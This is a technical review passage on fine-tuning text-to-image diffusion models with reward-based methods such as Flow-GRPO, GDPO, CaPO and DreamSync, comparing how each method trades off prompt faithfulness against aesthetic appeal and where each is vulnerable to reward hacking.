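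Tuning on PickScore without the penalty made the images less varied. They converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical pictures for the same prompt. Image quality didn't fall, probably because PickScore overlaps with the other measures. None of the scores in the table would reflect the loss of variety, since each is calculated for one image at a time.

The exact solution in the first section helps to explain both results, because it preserves the relative probabilities of images with the same reward. If the original model drew well-lit correct pictures four times as often as badly lit correct ones, the ideal tuned model does too, whatever the value of β. Without the penalty, any ratio between them gives the same expected reward, so the model can draw more badly lit pictures without losing reward. PickScore rarely gives two images exactly the same score, so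 without the penalty the highest expected reward comes from drawing the single top-scoring image every time.

### Why the penalty differs from stopping early

Stopping training early is a simpler way to keep a model close to the original, but Liu and colleagues argue that it doesn't have the same effect as the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy rose more slowly but eventually reached the same level as without it, and image quality stayed close to the original. Stopping an unpenalised run early gives up whatever accuracy the rest of the run would have added.

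Stopping early limits only how much the model changes, while the penalty also affects which changes it makes. A change that brings no reward still adds to the penalty, so training favours changes that raise accuracy over changes that only alter the style. The penalty makes training take longer, and Liu and colleagues also report that reward hacking still occurred on certain prompts.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had less success with the KL penalty when they tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. Flow-GRPO raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty but only to 21.84 with it, and the images made with the penalty looked worse. They say the penalty is hard to set because a high value blocks improvement and a low one doesn't prevent reward hacking. Their runs may also have been too short, because the penalty slows training so much.

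In *STAGE*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that a KL penalty can leave much of the drift in place. When they tuned the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on GenEval's rules, ordinary GRPO with the penalty raised its GenEval score from 0.78 to 0.86 but lowered its ImageReward score from 0.76 to 0.67. In a run with a weaker penalty, the model gradually lost the ability to draw things such as bicycles accurately.

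Ma and colleagues blame two features of the training. GenEval's rules often give the same score to images that look very different, so the model gets no consistent signal for choosing between them. Images for one prompt also often share almost the same background, which GRPO makes more likely in an image with a positive advantage and less likely in one with a negative advantage, adding noise.

The remedy weakens the training updates in regions that look alike across good and bad images. It also adds a small bonus for top-scoring images if the model's uncertainty while drawing them stays close to the original model's. With these changes, GenEval rose to 0.88 and ImageReward to 0.80. The base model and the GenEval rules were the same as before, so the earlier fall in ImageReward was avoidable under those rules. However, ImageReward is only a rough measure of appeal, and the gain of 0.04 over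 the original model is small.

### Tuning that raised both standards

Training an image model towards what people prefer to look at does not always make it less faithful to prompts. In *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, a model of human preferences, and tested it on GenEval, which measures prompt faithfulness. Its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 with ordinary Flow-GRPO and to 0.71 with their own method, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO.

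Flow-GRPO gives every denoising step the same credit, based on the finished image. A step that puts a bus in the wrong place can get credit because later steps corrected the mistake. At each step, Stepwise-Flow-GRPO estimates what the finished picture would look like, scores that estimate, and credits the step with the rise or fall in the score. These changes add up to the total improvement from the first estimate to the final image. The largest changes come early, when the model settles the layout, which may be why the method helped most with counting:

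| GenEval task | Before tuning | Flow-GRPO on PickScore | Stepwise-Flow-GRPO on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Attribute binding | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

These figures are for images generated with guidance, a standard setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on the result. Without guidance, both methods raised the score from 0.28 to 0.60, but much of that larger gain probably makes up for the missing guidance.

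The result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because PickScore takes the prompt into account and the training prompts came from GenEval, so the reward could teach some faithfulness directly. Savani and colleagues don't report a separate appeal score for these models. The best evidence that appeal rose comes from Liu and colleagues, whose PickScore training with the penalty raised the same base model's score on the LAION predictor from 5.39 to 5.92. Together, the two studies suggest that tuning on a preference reward can improve both faithfulness and appeal, at least on short prompts.

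Mao and colleagues went further and used a reward that isn't defined by either standard. For each prompt, they generated eight reference images with Qwen-Image, a stronger generator than Stable Diffusion 3, the model they were training. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish the references from Stable Diffusion 3's images. The classifier used features from DINO, a vision model trained without captions, for both the whole image and small patches of it. The more an image resembled the references, the higher its reward. As Stable Diffusion 3 improved, they kept training the classifier on its latest images, which made it harder for the generator to exploit a fixed error in the reward.

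The classifier used as the reward receives only the image, not the prompt, but GenEval still rose from 0.61 to 0.69 and accuracy at drawing requested text from 0.59 to 0.69. Twelve evaluators compared the tuned model's images with the original's on 100 prompts. They preferred the tuned model on aesthetics 72.4% of the time and also favoured it on prompt match and image quality. When the same team used PickScore or text accuracy as the reward instead, gains on one criterion came with some loss on another.

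Stable Diffusion 3 probably improved on both standards because its images became more like those of Qwen-Image, which was better on both. The reward had no rule for faithfulness or appeal, but the reference pictures contained examples of each. The result is weak evidence about whether Qwen-Image itself could improve on both. But it shows that Stable Diffusion 3 was well short of the point where improving on one standard would require getting worse on the other, since tuning the same network improved both.

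### Comparisons across models

A different kind of evidence comes from TRIG-Bench (2025), which Zhang, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Trade-offs in Image Generation*. It scores fourteen image generation and editing models on ten criteria, and each prompt tests two criteria at once. A multimodal model rates every image on each criterion with words such as "good", "medium" or "bad", and the benchmark converts the model's probabilities for these words into a score from 0 to 1.

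Two of the criteria, "aesthetics" and "relation", are close to appeal and faithfulness. "Relation" is whether the people and objects have the spatial and logical relationships that the prompt describes.

| Model | Aesthetics | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| FLUX | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Sana | 0.71 | 0.63 |
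| OmniGen | 0.70 | 0.63 |

There is no sign of a trade-off. DALL-E 3 leads on both criteria, and the correlation between the columns is about 0.82, or 0.44 without DALL-E 3. Neither figure is precise because there are so few models.

But this doesn't show that any single model can avoid a trade-off. Models differ in size, training data and budget, and a developer with more of each can improve both faithfulness and appeal. Suppose a small model can be tuned to score either 0.5 on faithfulness and 0.6 on appeal, or 0.6 and 0.5. A larger model can reach either 0.7 and 0.8, or 0.8 and 0.7. The two scores are positively correlated across all four versions, even though each model can gain on one only by losing on the other. A negative correlation across models would be just as inconclusive, because developers could have different aims. The three models on the GenOlympiad frontier in the first section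 may differ for that reason.

Zhang and colleagues also plot the individual images from each model and sort each pair of criteria into one of four types:

- Synergy means that at least 80% of the images score well on both.
- Bottleneck means that at least half score badly on both.
- Tilt means that, among the remaining images, the points fall mostly on one side of the trend line.
- Dispersion covers other pairs whose scores have a rank correlation of 0.7 or less.

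The paper's main example of a trade-off comes from Janus-Pro. For a prompt about a couple at sunset, with the man on the left, one image got the positions right but looked unrealistic, scoring 0.70 on relation and 0.25 on realism. Another reversed the positions but looked more realistic, scoring 0.44 on relation and 0.76 on realism. Some of the paper's maps accordingly list realism and relation as a dispersed pair. Aesthetics appears in the maps only under synergy, with criteria such as originality and style.

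However, dispersion is a poor test for a trade-off, because two unrelated criteria would have a correlation near zero and also count as dispersed. The plots also show how a model behaves as it is, not how it would behave after tuning. Janus-Pro may be able to produce an image with the man on the left and convincing light, even if each of the two images in the example lacks something.

The more relevant test is whether a given system can improve on both standards. Zhang and colleagues used their maps to correct weak spots, either by fine-tuning on images that balanced the criteria or by having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts. This raised Sana's score from 0.71 to 0.72 on aesthetics and from 0.63 to 0.67 on relation. These gains are small, and any that came from rewritten prompts do not show that the generator itself improved.

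### Checking that faithfulness gains are real

The evidence that faithfulness and aesthetic appeal can improve together is only as reliable as the faithfulness scores. *Flow-GRPO* used GenEval's detector both to compute the training reward and to score the test. As noted earlier, that detector makes mistakes on modern images, so the model could have learned to produce images that the detector wrongly counts as correct.

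Liu and colleagues ran two tests that make this a less likely explanation for most of the gain. In the first, they trained a model on prompts with 60 kinds of object, and its accuracy on 20 other kinds rose from 64% to 90%. In the second, a model trained only on prompts for two to four objects improved from 13% to 48% on prompts for five or six. On a separate benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, scores rose from 0.285 to 0.545 for two-dimensional positions and from 0.593 to 0.675 for number, though the texture score fell slightly.

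Gains on one benchmark don't always transfer to another. When Ma and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro with ordinary GRPO, its counting score on GenEval rose from 0.56 to 0.82, but its number score on T2I-CompBench went from 0.442 to 0.439. Their stabilised version also scored 0.82 for counting on GenEval but reached 0.528 on T2I-CompBench, a difference that testing on GenEval alone would have missed.

Li, Chen and colleagues used a second judge as well as separate benchmarks in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (November 2026). In their training method, a multimodal model acts as a critic. If the generator draws three monkeys for the prompt "four brown monkeys", the critic writes a fuller prompt, perhaps with four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. A generator that learned to imitate its own response to this prompt might learn to add the log and the sunset as well as correct the number.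 Li and colleagues therefore write a second version of the fuller prompt, changing only "four" to "three". The generator learns from the difference between its responses to the two prompts, so the log and the sunset largely cancel out.

The critic and the official judge for *GenEval 2* are both Qwen models, so a higher score could come from mistakes that Qwen models share. To check, Li and colleagues had InternVL3.5-38B, from a different family, answer the same questions about the images. They also ran the original GenEval, which uses a detector. The generators trained on half of the *GenEval 2* prompts. The first two scores below are Soft-TIFA geometric means on the other half, as percentages.

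| Generator | Official judge | Second judge | GenEval's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 44.7 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2 klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

The second judge gave higher scores throughout, but the gains were similar in size. The two judges may still share some errors, since both are multimodal language models answering the same questions. The detector works differently and also showed gains, though smaller ones. In a separate run with Qwen-Image-2512, both judges' scores improved greatly for attributes and counts but hardly at all for position.

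The same images also allow a fair test of appeal. Scores from ImageReward and a later version of HPSv2 rose for all three generators. The LAION predictor's score barely changed for Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2 klein and fell from 5.58 to 5.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. As with Flow-GRPO, faithfulness improved greatly with little or no loss of appeal.

A correct score can also hide changes that nobody requested, because question-based metrics check only what the prompt mentions. Li and colleagues looked for such changes by having InternVL answer four more questions about each image. They concerned warm sunset light, cold blue light, a plain background, and the look of a vintage film photograph. For a severe test, they instructed the critic to put sunset light into every prompt it rewrote. They then compared their method with an older one, which contrasts the critic's full prompt with a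 minimal edit of the user's. These are the results for Qwen-Image-2512:

| Training method | Soft-TIFA | Images with sunset light (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8 | 1.4 |
| Older method | 37.6 | 98.6 |
| Twin prompts | 49.3 | 1.2 |

The generator's Soft-TIFA score for faithfulness rose under the older method, even though the generator began to set almost every scene at sunset. The sunset count seems reliable, because Qwen3-VL-8B checked 12,000 of the study's images and agreed with InternVL about sunset light in 98.4% of them.

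The twin prompts did change style somewhat. With the ordinary critic, the share of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images with a plain background rose from 62% to 76%. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method keeps out unrequested scenery, but users didn't ask for plainer backgrounds either. The change resembles the simpler scenes that Janus-Pro produced after training with an object detector, and it may partly explain the lower LAION score.

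Li and colleagues also measured the effect of drift by adding increasing amounts of the critic's extra scenery back into the training signal. With the ordinary critic, the Soft-TIFA score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 30.7 with no extra scenery to 28.9 with a moderate amount and 26.5 with the largest. The second judge's score also fell, from 47.9 to 44.8. Here drift made the images less faithful, so limiting it helped with both the prompt and the style.

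## Ways of training for both criteria

Training for both standards requires combining the faithfulness and aesthetic scores into one training signal, because GRPO needs a single advantage for each image and DPO needs a single preferred image in each pair. The methods below differ mainly in how they combine the scores, and therefore in how much an image's appeal can make up for errors in following the prompt.

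### Adding the rewards together

The simplest method is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × faithfulness + w₂ × appeal

Suppose a generator produces four images for one prompt. Faithfulness is the share of questions an image passes, appeal is a rating out of 10, and both weights are 1.

| Image | Faithfulness | Appeal | Raw sum | Advantage from the raw sum | Sum of standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
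| A | 1.0 | 4 | 5.0 | −0.32 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.6 | 2 | 2.6 | −1.44 | −1.79 |
| D | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 | 1.25 | 0.00 |

D has the highest raw sum, although it fails more of the prompt than any other image. A is the only image that matches the whole prompt, but its advantage is negative, so GRPO would make images like it less likely. Nobody chose to make appeal count for this much; it does because the appeal scores spread over six points and the faithfulness scores over 0.6.

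The last column standardises each score within the group before adding. A and B now share first place. Ban and colleagues train this way, using a method called group-decoupled normalisation (GDPO). For reward k and image j, the advantage is

A_k(j) = (r_k(j) − μ_k) / σ_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the average and standard deviation of that reward over the images for the same prompt. The total advantage is the weighted sum

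A(j) = w₁A₁(j) + w₂A₂(j)

Ordinary GRPO adds first and standardises afterwards, which lets the reward with the larger spread dominate.

In this example, a weight of 10 on faithfulness would produce the same ranking without GDPO. But the spread of each reward differs from prompt to prompt, so no fixed weight has the same effect on every prompt. GDPO adjusts automatically, though it also magnifies trivial differences. If three images pass all 20 questions and the fourth fails one, the fourth gets a faithfulness advantage of −1.7, the same as if it had failed all 20.

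### A checklist combined with PickScore

Ban and colleagues used GDPO to combine PickScore with their checklist reward, giving each a weight of 1. The checklist reward is the share of questions an image passes, taking dependencies between questions into account. After 1,250 steps, FLUX.1-dev's faithfulness rose by 10.5% and its PickScore by 3.5%. If PickScore started near 22.7, as assumed earlier, it gained about 0.8 points, enough to win roughly 69% of votes against the original model by the Bradley-Terry formula. Training on the checklist alone raised faithfulness by only 6.8%, so adding PickScore didn't reduce the gain in faithfulness.

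The faithfulness gains also appear on the two benchmarks that Gemini 3 Flash scored:

| Base model | Tuned on | Arena-T2I Hard | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Medium | nothing | 0.328 | 0.894 |
| SD3.5 Medium | checklist and PickScore | 0.405 | 0.915 |
| SD3.5 Medium | four preference rewards | 0.322 | 0.887 |
| FLUX.1-dev | nothing | 0.446 | 0.902 |
| FLUX.1-dev | checklist and PickScore | 0.529 | 0.935 |
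| FLUX.1-dev | four preference rewards | 0.461 | 0.906 |

The four preference rewards were PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward 2.0, added with weights that balanced their scales. With Gemini as the judge, the model tuned on all four won only 38.2% of comparisons with the untuned model on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and 51.0% on FLUX.1-dev. Ban and colleagues think the four rewards share a bias towards looks, which adding them amplifies. Adding them also can't supply information about faithfulness that all four lack.

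In the human votes mentioned earlier, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on both the checklist and PickScore beat six other versions of the model in 64.1% of 1,899 comparisons. Excluding comparisons with the very weak ImageReward version, the share was 60.0%. People preferred the combined version only slightly to the untuned model, choosing it 55.9% of the time, with a rough 95% interval of 52% to 59%.

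It won 170 of 242 votes against the model tuned on four preference rewards. By the same Bradley-Terry calculation, the preference-tuned model would win about 35% of human votes against the untuned model, with an interval of 28% to 42%. Gemini's figure was similar, at 38.2%, so the poor result doesn't seem to be specific to the automatic judge.

The judge's instructions favour faithfulness, however, which gives an advantage to a model trained on it. Only three of the seven listed criteria apply to a single image with no lettering and no input picture. Two of these concern the match with the prompt, and the third covers technical quality, looks and realism together. Gemini preferred the combined version to the untuned model 60.9% of the time, five percentage points more often than people did.

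Ban and colleagues also report separate win rates for faithfulness and aesthetics, but neither is very reliable. The faithfulness figures come from a keyword search of the judge's written reasoning, which failed to classify 30% to 40% of the judgments. The "aesthetics" figures come from the judge's single score for the whole comparison. They are almost identical to the overall win rates (59.7% and 59.8% against the PickScore model, for instance), so they don't separately measure which images looked better. The main evidence that appeal improved is therefore the rise in PickScore, which was one of the training rewards.

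### What the combined reward owes to each part

GDPO may not explain much of this success. Ban and colleagues trained another copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a plain weighted sum of the same two rewards. GDPO beat it by 51.3% to 48.7%, a gap that chance could easily produce with 1,000 prompts. The plain sum won on faithfulness by 57.2% to 42.8%.

One possible reason is that the checklist scores varied more within each group than the PickScores did. The plain sum would then have favoured faithfulness, and standardising would have shifted weight towards PickScore. In the four-image example, standardising had the opposite effect because the appeal scores varied more. GDPO makes the two rewards count about equally, which may give faithfulness more or less weight than a plain sum would.

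Other experiments changed the checklist. The table shows how often the full method beat each variant:

| Variant | Full method's wins overall (%) | Full method's wins on faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, dependencies ignored | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| The same 15 general questions for every prompt | 53.4 | 62.1 |
| One flat list covering both standards, no PickScore | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| Dependent questions about both standards, no PickScore | 51.7 | 39.7 |

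The overall margins are small, and the last could be due to chance. The clearest result is that questions written for the particular prompt do better on faithfulness than general ones, such as whether "the key objects" are present.

The two variants without PickScore were more faithful than the full method, which Ban and colleagues accept is a compromise. In the last variant, the questions about how well an object is drawn also penalise missing objects, because an image without the cat fails the question about the cat's fur too. Asking these questions took about ten times as much computing as PickScore. Even the ordinary checklist needs a lot of computing, since a typical set-up used 40 GPUs to answer the questions, compared with eight to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

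### Choosing pairs from the frontier

Lee and colleagues designed CaPO, the method that kept most of SDXL's faithfulness when they tuned it on VILA, for several rewards at once. It first turns each reward into an expected win rate against other images for the same prompt:

calibrated reward of image i = average over the other images j of σ(r_i − r_j)

In the four-image example, the appeal scores of 4, 6, 2 and 8 become 0.34, 0.66, 0.05 and 0.95. Raising an appeal score that is already the highest adds little, which reduces the incentive for reward hacking.

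VQAScore isn't a Bradley-Terry score, so for faithfulness they use the ratio s_i/(s_i + s_j) as the chance of winning. If the faithfulness scores in the example were VQAScores, they would become 0.63, 0.56, 0.47 and 0.34. Both rewards are now on a scale from 0 to 1, but appeal still varies much more. The average of the two is highest for D, at 0.65, followed by B at 0.61. Calibration alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the rewards count equally.

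The second part of CaPO avoids adding the scores when it chooses training pairs. It sorts the images for a prompt into two sets:

1. The preferred set contains images that no other image dominates.
2. The rejected set contains images at the other extreme, which don't dominate any other image.
3. An image that meets both conditions is filtered out of the preferred set.

The trainer then samples one image from each set. In the example, A and B both dominate C, so either can be the preferred image in a pair with C. D neither dominates another image nor is dominated by one, so the trainer doesn't use it as a preferred image. The method doesn't require ranking A against B.

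The training loss partly reintroduces that decision, because it trains the model to favour the preferred image by an amount equal to the difference in average calibrated reward. The difference is 0.35 for B over C and 0.23 for A over C, so the model learns a stronger preference for B. The preferred image also doesn't have to dominate the image it is paired with, because the trainer draws from the two sets at random.

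Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL on MPS, VQAScore and VILA together. The table compares the result with CaPO on each reward alone, as win rates against the untuned model:

| Tuned on | Wins on MPS (%) | Wins on VQAScore (%) | Wins on VILA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPS | 61.1 | 49.7 | 64.9 |
| VQAScore | 55.5 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| VILA | 54.1 | 49.6 | 83.1 |
| All three | 61.2 | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Training on all three rewards lost a little of the gain on VILA but had a slightly higher win rate on VQAScore than training on VQAScore alone. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also improved on all three, with win rates of 59.0%, 55.7% and 69.3%. GenEval, which wasn't a training reward, rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Counting and attribute binding improved, but position didn't.

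Most of the improvement probably came from using all three rewards rather than from choosing pairs by the frontier. When Lee and colleagues chose pairs by the sum of the calibrated rewards instead, SDXL still achieved about 60% of the gain in average VQAScore and 80% of that in VILA. Merging the weights of three models, each tuned on one reward, gave results similar to those from the sum.

People noticed a much smaller difference than the scores imply. They preferred the tuned SDXL to the original in 54.5% of comparisons and the tuned Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in 53.5%. Each test had 200 pairs with five raters per pair. The instructions asked for the "better looking" image, but the example of a good choice was both beautiful and faithful to the text. So the study measured something close to overall preference and can't show whether people saw an improvement in beauty and faithfulness separately.

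### Using the frontier as a target

The best achievable scores depend on the prompt. A request for one apple may allow perfect faithfulness and high appeal, while a crowded scene may not. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that using a single target for all prompts encourages reward hacking. If the generator can't reach the target for a prompt by making better images, it can still get closer by exploiting errors in the reward.

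One method gives each prompt its own target. Before training, the generator draws 50 images per prompt, and the ones that no other image dominates form that prompt's frontier. During training, the method moves the scores of dominated images towards this frontier. It decides which image moves where by optimal transport, which matches the two sets of scores so that the total squared distance between them is as small as possible. This matching spreads the images across the frontier points instead of sending them all to the most attractive one.

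The method began with four rewards: CLIP similarity, HPS, and the group's earlier ICT and HP scores, which measure prompt content and looks, respectively. At intervals, GPT-4o checked the images for early signs of reward hacking. When it found them, the method dropped the reward responsible and returned to an earlier version of the model. Only ICT and HP remained after these checks. In the last stage, the model trained on its own latest images as targets, so that the best achievable combinations of faithfulness and appeal could keep improving.

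Ba and colleagues also propose a stricter way to report results. Average scores can rise on both standards even if different images account for each gain. They therefore count the share of images that beat the original model's on every score. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 48.0% of images improved on both ICT and HP, compared with 36.2% for the best alternative, training on HP alone.

The lead may be smaller than that. The model trained on HP alone beat the original on ICT for 52.5% of prompts and on HP for 90.3%. If these are outright wins on the same set of prompts, it must have won on both for at least 42.7% of them, more than the reported 36.2%. Ties might explain the discrepancy. The comparison also doesn't include a weighted sum of ICT and HP alone, so some of the advantage over the weighted sums may come from dropping the two weaker rewards.

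Ten annotators preferred the new method's images to the original model's in 76.3% of comparisons, and to those of the model trained on HP alone in 61.3%. They judged prompt match and visual appeal together, so it isn't clear how much each improved. The new method's images won only 43.6% of comparisons on CLIP similarity. CLIP gives lower scores to richly detailed images, so this result doesn't show a loss of faithfulness, but ICT can't rule one out because it was used as a training reward. Checking the images with questions based on their prompts would be a better test.

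### Letting the scorers vote

Another way to avoid the scale problem is to record only which image each scorer rates higher and ignore the size of the difference. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) takes pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic and has PickScore, HPS, CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor vote on each pair. The image with more votes becomes the preferred one, and DPO training continues as usual.

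A vote counts a tiny lead the same as a huge one. If three scorers rate a picture with one cup missing very slightly higher, it wins by three votes to one, however much higher CLIP scores the other picture. The choice of scorers also matters. Only one of the four measures prompt match alone, one ignores the prompt, and the other two mix the standards. Replacing one of the mixed scorers with a question-based metric would give faithfulness more influence. Four scorers can also tie. The paper's formula gives a tied pair a label of zero, from which the model would learn nothing, but in the paper's description the second image wins.

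In a test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, voting did better than adding the scores, whether or not the scores were standardised first. These are win rates against the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic prompts:

| How the scores were combined | HPS (%) | CLIP (%) | PickScore (%) | LAION predictor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Standardised sum | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
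| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

The vote's largest advantage is on CLIP, the measure closest to faithfulness, but voting accounts for only part of the improvement. Tamboli and colleagues also replaced the reference model in the DPO loss with the current model every 100 steps, which lets the generator move further from the original. With voting but no replacement, the win rates were 63.0%, 60.9%, 47.1% and 53.9%. The rates on HPS and PickScore were lower than those of ordinary DPO trained on people's own choices.

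The results also call for caution because the researchers evaluated them with the same scorers that voted. They generated five images for each prompt and used the highest score on each measure, so the image with the best CLIP score could be different from the one with the best aesthetic score. A model trained on PickScore's choices alone won only 43.8% of comparisons on PickScore, which suggests single runs in this set-up are erratic.

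The balance didn't always hold with newer models either. On all three sets of prompts, SDXL trained by voting won at least 78% of comparisons scored by CLIP, but it won 44%, 66% and 42% of those scored by the LAION predictor. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium improved on all four scores, with win rates between 58% and 64%.

### Setting a minimum for each standard

*DreamSync* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used an earlier and simpler approach. Its generator produced eight images for each of 28,250 prompts. An image had to score at least 0.9 on questions about the prompt and 0.6 on VILA, and the most appealing image that passed both tests became a training example. The generator then learned to imitate these examples, and the process ran three times.

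With nine questions or fewer, one wrong answer rules an image out, so beauty can't make up for a missing cup. This is close to the tie-breaking rule in the section on appeal, but it also sets a minimum for looks.

SDXL improved on both standards. Its score rose from 83.4 to 86.3 on the DSG prompts and from 60.9 to 64.3 on VILA, both out of 100. Human raters answered about eight questions for each of 1,060 images, and the share of correct details rose from 70.9% to 74.3%. The older Stable Diffusion 1.4 gained less, with increases of 1.2 points on DSG and 0.3 on VILA.

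Sun and colleagues also tested each filter alone for one round. Filtering for faithfulness raised the VILA score for appeal from 60.9 to 61.9, and filtering for appeal raised faithfulness from 83.5 to 83.8, so neither filter harmed the other standard. Using both filters together gave 84.7 on faithfulness and 62.8 on VILA.

The main drawback is that a difficult prompt may contribute nothing to training, because none of its eight images passes both tests. In the four-image example, no image would qualify if the minimums were 0.9 for faithfulness and 6 for appeal. In the first round, a little over a quarter of the prompts produced a training example. That share rose as the generator improved, but the prompts that were hardest for it still contributed the least.

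Ban and colleagues tried a version of this method on newer models. They required each image to reach the median on both the checklist and PickScore, then kept the most faithful one, using PickScore to break ties. Faithfulness on Arena-T2I Hard rose from 0.328 to 0.351 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.446 to 0.492 for FLUX.1-dev. But based on people's votes, the tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium would win only about 41% of comparisons with the untuned model, so putting faithfulness first in the filter didn't protect the images' overall quality.

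### Pairs that differ on only one standard

All of these methods start with images that may differ in both faithfulness and appeal. Another approach is to build image pairs in which only one of these criteria can explain the preference.

For appeal, the two images can share a half-finished picture. Step-aware preference optimisation (SPO), which Liang, Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works as follows:

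1. The generator removes noise up to a certain step.
2. It takes the next step several times with different random noise, which gives several versions of the same unfinished picture.
3. A reward model that can score unfinished pictures picks a better and a worse version as a training pair.
4. The generator continues from one of the versions, chosen at random, and repeats the comparison at the next step.

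Once the layout has settled, all the versions have the same cups in the same places, and a cup missing from one is missing from all. A preference between them therefore mostly concerns light, texture and detail. Shared mistakes are a problem for a general preference reward, but they help here because training can improve looks with little pressure to change what is in the picture. Looks and content are less separate in the earliest steps, which still affect the layout.

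For faithfulness, the pair can consist of one image with two prompts. Text preference optimisation takes an image with a correct caption, such as "two blue cups to the left of a red book", and has a language model write a wrong one, such as "three blue cups to the left of a red book". The DPO loss then compares prompts instead of images:

−log σ( β log [p(image | right prompt)/p₀(image | right prompt)] − β log [p(image | wrong prompt)/p₀(image | wrong prompt)] )

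Both terms of the loss contain the same image, so its beauty can't favor one prompt over the other. The loss falls only if the image depends more on the words that differ between the prompts. The method also needs no human votes or second image. Training CLIP on captions with wrong numbers used a similar idea and greatly improved its counting.

If the wrong prompts change only colours and numbers, the generator learns little about position. A wrong prompt also has to clearly mismatch the image, and replacing "a red book" with "a red notebook" might not be enough. The loss can also fall because the generator gets worse at producing the image from the wrong prompt, even if it gets no better at producing it from the right one.

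A developer could use image pairs judged on prompt faithfulness and pairs judged on aesthetic appeal in the same training run. Each kind would give a clean signal about its own standard, but the developer would still have to decide how many of each to use and how strongly to weight them.

### The value judgment in each method

Every method answers, openly or not, how much appeal it takes to make up for a mistake. The four images show how far the answers differ:

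| Method | Result for the four images | Treatment of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weighted sum | D is best | one point of appeal offsets getting the whole prompt wrong |
| GDPO | A and B are equally good | one point of appeal offsets a tenth of the prompt, in this group |
| CaPO's choice of pairs | A and B are both better than C | no exchange rate |
| Vote by one faithfulness scorer and two appeal scorers that agree | D is best | the majority decides, whatever the size of the mistake |
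| Minimum of 0.9 for faithfulness, then appeal | A is the only one accepted | appeal can't offset it |

A fixed exchange rate is at least easy to state and criticise, whereas GDPO's rate changes with the prompt. If the four images had differed a tenth as much in faithfulness, one point of appeal would have offset only a hundredth of the prompt. A small mistake is therefore penalised more when the other images are nearly perfect, even if a developer sets both weights to 1, which may seem to treat the standards equally.

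Without an exchange rate between faithfulness and beauty, a frontier drawn from many images per prompt can include a beautiful picture that ignores most of the prompt, as long as no other image is at least as good on both standards. CaPO would treat that picture as a good example if it dominated even one other image. This suits a developer who wants to keep a range of options, but not one building a tool for worksheets.

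A minimum suits the worksheet but may be too strict for the café wall, where it would reject a beautiful picture over a detail the customer doesn't care about. It also depends heavily on the list of questions, since a missing spoon can disqualify an image just like a missing cup, unless the developer marks some questions as essential.

A developer can keep faithfulness first without discarding difficult prompts by ranking the images for each prompt by faithfulness and using appeal only to break ties, as Ban and colleagues did in their filter. Even if no image is fully correct, the generator can still learn from the difference between an image with four correct details and one with five. On easy or vague prompts, where many images are fully correct, appeal would decide most of the ranking.
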